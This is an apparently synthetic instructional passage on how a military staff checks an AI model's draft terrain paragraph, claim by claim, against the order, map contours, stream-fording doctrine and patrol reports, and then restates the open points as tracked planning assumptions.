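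The staff has the order, a radio and perhaps a 1:50,000 map sheet. The order gives grid references for the hill (24100 68300) and the bridge (27100 66500), both in the same lettered square, and nothing else about the terrain.

### Marking the origin of each claim

Most of the sentences contain several claims with different origins, so the staff splits them up before checking anything.

| Words in the draft | Origin | Cheapest useful check |
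|---|---|---|
| "Hill 412", "the bridge" | Supplied | The order |
| "to the southeast" | Computed | Arithmetic |
| "4 km" | Looks computed, but does not follow from the grid references | Arithmetic |
| "overlooks" | Recalled | Contours on the sheet, then a soldier at the bridge |
| "can be forded" | Recalled | Reconnaissance |
| "throughout" | Recalled | One counterexample on the sheet |
| "gives cover to a company" | Recalled | The definition of cover, then the sheet |
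| "battalion avenue of approach" | Recalled | Width on the sheet, then reconnaissance of the soil |
| "only" | Recalled | One counterexample on the sheet |

The staff can use the order to confirm parts of the first sentence but nothing in the other three. They then do the easiest checks first, because refuting a claim with an easy check can make a harder one unnecessary. If the sheet shows a cliff beside the stream, nobody has to walk the whole bank to test "throughout".

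### Arithmetic and consistency

The bridge is 3,000 meters east and 1,800 meters south of the hill, so the distance is √(3,000² + 1,800²) = 3,499 meters. The draft's 4 kilometers is half a kilometer too long. Both references end in zeros, so they may be six-digit references that someone padded, but even then the distance is between 3.36 and 3.64 kilometers. The error would matter to a platoon on the hill with a missile that reaches 3,750 meters, because the draft wrongly puts the bridge out of range.

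A grid bearing is the angle clockwise from the map's north-south grid lines. Here it is 90° + arctan(1,800 / 3,000) = 121°. On an eight-point compass, southeast runs from 112.5° to 157.5°, so the stated direction is correct.

Next the staff looks for statements that can't both be true. The bearing from the hill to the bridge is 121°, so the bearing back is 180° more, or 301°, which is northwest. If another page of the draft puts the hill north of the bridge, one of the two pages is wrong. Streams run downhill, so there is also an error if the draft has the stream flowing from this bridge, at about 350 meters, to a village at 365 meters.

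Such tests need two statements about the same thing, and a short paragraph has few such pairs, but two sentences in this paragraph are related. If vehicles can ford the stream everywhere, the stream doesn't confine a battalion to the road and its bridge, so something else must make the road the only avenue. Steep slopes or thick forest could do that, but the draft mentions neither.

### What the contours can settle

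Contour lines join points of equal height. The U.S. Army's *Map Reading and Land Navigation* (2001) explains how to estimate heights between them. Secrecy News, a blog on government secrecy, obtained a copy of a 2005 edition that the Army had not approved for public release.

The staff's map sheet has a contour interval of 20 meters. The bridge lies about midway between the 340- and 360-meter contours, which gives its elevation of 350 meters. A spur, a tongue of higher ground jutting from a ridge, crosses the line between the hill and the bridge 1,400 meters from the hill, at about 25300 67580. The spur's highest contour is 380 meters, and the clearance formula puts the sight line there at 387 meters.

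The manual's rule for a hilltop is to add half the contour interval to the last contour. This puts the top of the spur at 390 meters, high enough to block the view by 3 meters, but that is only an estimate. The top could be anywhere from 380 to just under 400 meters, so the sight line could clear it by as much as 7 meters or hit the spur as much as 13 meters below the top. The bridge's height is uncertain too, and a 10-meter error there would move the sight line at the spur by 4 meters. Given both uncertainties, the sheet isn't precise enough to show whether "overlooks" is correct.

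Drawing the ground more carefully doesn't settle how high the spur rises. The U.S. Marine Corps teaches its new officers that studying the contours or walking the ground is enough for many purposes, and that a profile, a side view of the ground along one line, gives more precision. To draw one, the officer lays lined paper along the line on the map, marks the height wherever a contour crosses it, and joins the marks with a smooth curve. On the spur, the curve has to rise above the 380 mark and come down again, but the officer has to guess its highest point, which is the most important one in the drawing.

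Trees on the spur could settle the question. The U.S. Army tells map readers to add 15 meters to the ground elevation where the map is dark green, unless they know the height of the trees. That would put the top of a wooded spur at 395 meters or more, high enough to block the view even if the bridge is as high as 360 meters. The staff's sheet shows the spur as open ground, but its map information dates from 2009, according to the lower left margin, just below the word "LEGEND". Pines planted that year could block the view by now.

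Soldiers on a summit stand out against the sky, so a platoon would probably sit lower down. From ten meters below the top, its sight line would cross the spur at 381 meters.

The staff can get a better answer than the sheet gives by radioing a patrol at the bridge and asking it to look back toward the hill along grid bearing 301°. A compass measures from magnetic north, so where magnetic north lies 11° west of grid north, the compass should read 312°. From the bridge, the spur and the hill both rise about 1° above the horizontal, so the patrol could easily mistake the spur for Hill 412. If friendly troops hold the hill, one of them can show a lamp at an agreed time to identify it.

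This takes a few minutes and may be more reliable than a computed answer from higher headquarters. The margin is about 3 meters, so an elevation grid with errors of 5 meters would not settle the question either.

The full check requires a topographic map, but a unit may have to work with whatever map it can find. According to the Army's manual, many American troops in Grenada used a British tourist map. On a map without contours, the staff can measure distances and look for bridges, but it can't check a claim that one place "overlooks" another.

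### A ford is a place

The U.S. Army's *Engineer Reconnaissance* (2016) defines a ford as a location where the current, the bottom and the approaches let people or vehicles cross a water barrier without losing contact with the bottom. So the draft is correct only if every location along the stream meets these conditions. A map may mark a ford, but a patrol has to find out whether it can be crossed today.

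| What the patrol finds out | How | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Pole or weighted rope, every 3 meters along the crossing line | Each vehicle has a fording limit in its technical manual |
| Current | Time a floating object over a measured distance | Above 1.5 meters per second the Army classes it as swift |
| Bed | Mud, clay, sand, gravel or rock, and in what proportions | It largely decides whether vehicles get through |
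| Banks | Slope and soil on both sides | The first vehicles soak the approach, and later ones may get stuck |

A stream 15 meters wide needs six soundings, counting both edges. *Measuring Stream Width*, an Army course text, has soldiers time a floating object several times and use the average. If the object covers 30 meters in an average of 25 seconds, the current is 1.2 meters per second, which is moderate.

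The patrol can also measure the stream's width without entering the water. A soldier takes a compass bearing to a point directly opposite, then walks along the bank until the bearing to that point has changed by 45 degrees. The distance walked equals the width.

These measurements go out of date quickly. The Army wants patrols to recheck depth and current during and right after bad weather, and warns that a storm miles away can cause a flash flood. *Ford and Ferry Reconnaissance Reports*, another course text, has soldiers record width, depth and current at low, mean and high water as well as on the day of the visit. They take the figures for those three levels from local records or marks on the banks.

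The North Carolina National Guard has published an account of a crossing where neither the driver nor the vehicle commander checked the water's depth or speed. Their truck, which was leading a convoy and carrying 12 soldiers, had already driven through two stretches of standing water when it reached a hard-surfaced crossing that did not normally have high water. The water looked fairly calm, but the creek was more than seven feet deep and flowing at over 5 miles per hour. The truck floated, the current carried it more than 70 meters downstream, and nine soldiers died.

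Five miles per hour is about 2.2 meters per second. The U.S. Army's *Crossing the Gap … Safely* (2012) notes that the pressure of moving water rises with the square of its speed, so this current pushed about five times as hard as a current of 1 meter per second would.

A model working from text about that creek might well have described the crossing as usable, since on most days it was. Even when a model correctly recalls a claim about a ford, the claim describes the ford's usual state, and the staff needs to know its state at the hour of the attack.

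The Army's map symbol for a ford has a slot each for the current, length, width, bottom and depth, and the patrol enters a question mark for anything it couldn't determine. The sentence "The stream can be forded" has no such slots, so a reader can't tell from it that the depth is unknown.

### What the wood can do for a company

The word "cover" in the third sentence is probably wrong whatever the wood is like, because trees mainly provide concealment. Under shellfire, a wood may even be more dangerous than open ground, because shells that burst in the treetops send fragments downward.

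The wood measures 12 by 8 millimeters on the sheet, or 600 by 400 meters on the ground, which is large enough to hide a company. The contours can also show cover. A V pointing toward higher ground marks a small valley, where soldiers may be safe from direct fire across the slope. The Army's map-reading manual describes such valleys as having little or no room for maneuver, so vehicles might not fit.

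The sheet doesn't show how well the trees hide anyone this month, because leaves fall, farmers clear woods and fires burn them. Even a dense wood may not hide a company from thermal sights, a limit the Army acknowledged in 2001. The strongest claim the sheet supports is roughly that the wood "may hide a company from observers on the ground."

### "Throughout" and "only"

Most of the work of confirming the paragraph comes from these two words. Suppose the stream runs for 5 kilometers through the battalion's area and a patrol measures one crossing line every 100 meters. At 20 minutes each, 50 lines take about 17 hours, and rain could make the patrol start again.

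One place where vehicles can't enter the water is enough to disprove "throughout", so the staff should look where such a place is most likely. On the sheet, contours that touch or nearly touch indicate a cliff. The officer runs a finger along the stream and finds contours like this at 27600 66100, about 640 meters from the bridge, so "throughout" is false. This check takes perhaps two minutes.

Without a cliff, the staff can send one patrol to confirm a ford near the place where the battalion wants to cross, which takes half an hour. The plan needs only one place where vehicles can ford, so the staff doesn't have to sample the whole stream. Even if a patrol tested five random places and found all five fordable, as much as 45 percent of the stream could still be unfordable at the usual 95 percent confidence.

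The word "only" means the sentence makes two claims, that the valley road is a battalion avenue and that nothing else is. One place that is too narrow would be enough to refute the first claim. The road itself is a few meters wide, so the staff measures the open ground on either side. At its narrowest, the valley floor is 3.2 centimeters wide on the sheet, or 1.6 kilometers on the ground, just above the 1.5 kilometers typical for a mechanized battalion.

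To refute the second part, the staff has to find another avenue, which also means making a claim about a whole route. The Army's map-reading manual describes a quick way to find possible avenues. The officer traces ridge crests in red or brown and streams and low ground in blue, which makes the open stretches between them stand out. Here there is a strip of farmland south of the stream, 1.7 kilometers wide at its narrowest, with widely spaced contours.

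The sheet has no information about the soil, so it can't show that tanks can cross this farmland. But to keep the word "only", the staff would have to rule out every other route, and it can't rule out this one. The draft also doesn't specify the kind of battalion. Infantry on foot could come through the wood or along a ridge, and the Army also counts routes by air as avenues of approach.

### When a patrol is worth sending

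The staff can't check everything, and a patrol takes time and exposes soldiers to danger. A simple rule is to check a claim when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the loss if it is, exceeds the burden of checking it. The table applies the rule to a claim that vehicles can ford the stream 400 meters above the bridge. The figures are illustrative and count only soldiers' time.

| | The main attack crosses there | A supply section may use it as a spare route |
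|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim is wrong | 30% | 30% |
| Loss if it is wrong | 600 soldiers wait 5 hours: 3,000 soldier-hours | 20 soldiers take a 2-hour detour: 40 soldier-hours |
| Chance times loss | 900 | 12 |
| Cost of a patrol | 8 soldiers for 6 hours: 48 soldier-hours | 48 |
| Decision | Send the patrol | Record an assumption |

Both columns have the same claim and the same chance of error, but different losses. A patrol is worthwhile for the main attack if the chance of error is above 48 / 3,000, or 1.6 percent. For the supply section, a patrol would not be worthwhile at any chance of error.

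The staff should not take the chance of error from the model's stated confidence. If they ask how sure the model is about the ford and get the answer "99 percent", the chance of error falls to 1 percent and the expected loss to 30 soldier-hours. Under the rule, they would then not send the patrol, although they have learned nothing new about the stream. The 99 percent is another recalled claim, and whatever caused an error about the ford could also make the stated confidence wrong. Asking again adds little, because a model can repeat a wrong answer consistently.

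The staff's own record is a better source. If the staff has checked 20 of the model's recalled claims about this area and found 6 wrong, 30 percent is a reasonable estimate of the model's error rate there. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 percent, but the decision about the main attack is the same throughout that range. A staff with no record can start with a pessimistic guess, because models recalled small places badly in GPSBench.

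The rule assumes that the staff would change its plan if the patrol brought bad news, and it doesn't account for the risk to lives. Saving soldier-hours never justifies driving into unmeasured water. So the supply section goes without a patrol, but its soldiers still check the depth and current when they arrive. Texas A&M's *Fording Steps for Military Vehicles* (2025) recommends sending a strong swimmer with a depth gauge or stick, a safety rope and, if available, a life vest, once the current is safe. Its advice on weighing risks also covers planners who send soldiers to "known" crossings.

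### The corrected paragraph

After these checks, the staff can write the following:

"Hill 412 (24100 68300) is 3.5 km northwest of the bridge (27100 66500). A spur at 25300 67580 may block the view between them. Vehicles cannot enter the stream at 27600 66100, where the sheet shows a cliff. The wood north of the road may hide a company from observers on the ground but does not protect it from artillery. A mechanized battalion may be able to use the valley floor along the road (1.6 km wide at its narrowest) or the farmland south of the stream (1.7 km). The map information dates from 2009."

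Three matters remain open. In *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*, Marshall (2011) cites joint U.S. doctrine, which distinguishes facts, which are known to be true, from assumptions, which planners take to be true when they have no facts. The draft presented all its recalled claims as facts. The staff now lists the open ones as assumptions, each with a task that could replace it with a fact.

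| Open question | Assumption for now | Reconnaissance task |
|---|---|---|
| Does Hill 412 overlook the bridge? | Friendly troops on the hill can't see the bridge. Enemy troops there can. | Patrol at the bridge: look along grid bearing 301° for a lamp on the hill, and report by radio |
| Can tanks ford the stream 400 meters above the bridge, at 26900 66850? | They can | Engineers: report depth, current, bed and both banks before the attack, and again after any rain |
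| Can tanks cross the farmland? | Enemy tanks can. Friendly tanks can't. | Scouts: report ditches and soft ground along the whole strip |

Two of the rows deliberately make opposite assumptions about the same ground. When the staff doesn't know whether a view is clear, the safe assumption depends on which side would benefit from it, so a single sentence such as "Hill 412 overlooks the bridge" can't be a safe assumption about both sides. The assumption about the ford, by contrast, is optimistic because the plan for the main attack depends on it, so checking the ford is the most urgent task.

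Marine Corps University's *Assumptions* advises planners to record and track their assumptions and, if possible, send them to higher headquarters, which may then investigate. It adds that plans contain assumptions but orders don't, because an assumption becomes a risk once the operation starts. The staff therefore has until the order goes out to get answers. If the engineers haven't reached the ford by then, the commander has to accept the risk or choose the bridge.

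The label "assumption" also has to stay with the sentence about the ford whenever someone copies it. Planners at the next level down normally treat a higher commander's assumptions as facts, so a battalion that receives the sentence without its label will probably not send anyone to check the ford.

### Would it have been quicker to start afresh?

For this paragraph, checking the model's analysis takes at least as long as doing the analysis without a model. On a rough estimate, the check takes 50 minutes: 5 to mark the origins, 5 for the arithmetic and consistency tests, 25 for the work on the sheet, 5 for the radio calls and 10 for the rewriting. An officer who began with the sheet would need about 40: 25 to trace the ridges and measure the corridors, 5 for the radio and 10 for writing. The patrols are necessary either way.

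Without a map sheet, the check takes about 15 minutes, and little of the draft passes. The staff is left with a distance and a direction, which it could have worked out from the order, and a list of open questions. The questions are useful, but an experienced officer could have written them by going through the five OAKOC headings.

Checking a draft is quicker than writing from the sheet when the draft mostly restates the order. For example, checking a list of twenty bridges with load limits from the engineer annex takes about a minute per bridge, which is less effort than writing the list out. In the worked example, writing a sentence from the sheet takes about 10 minutes and checking a recalled one takes about 12. If checking a supplied sentence takes one minute, checking the whole draft is quicker as long as no more than about four-fifths of its sentences contain recalled claims. Here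 all four do, so starting with the sheet would have been quicker. The staff could have seen this after the first 5 minutes, once it had marked where each claim came from, and put the draft aside then.

Starting afresh has another advantage, because checking a draft tests only what it contains. This draft has no sentence about key terrain, and an officer could check every word without noticing the omission. Someone working through the headings would have to write something under key terrain and would probably look again at the spur. The spur is only 2.1 kilometers from the bridge, well within the range of the missile on Hill 412, and may be the better place to put the platoon.
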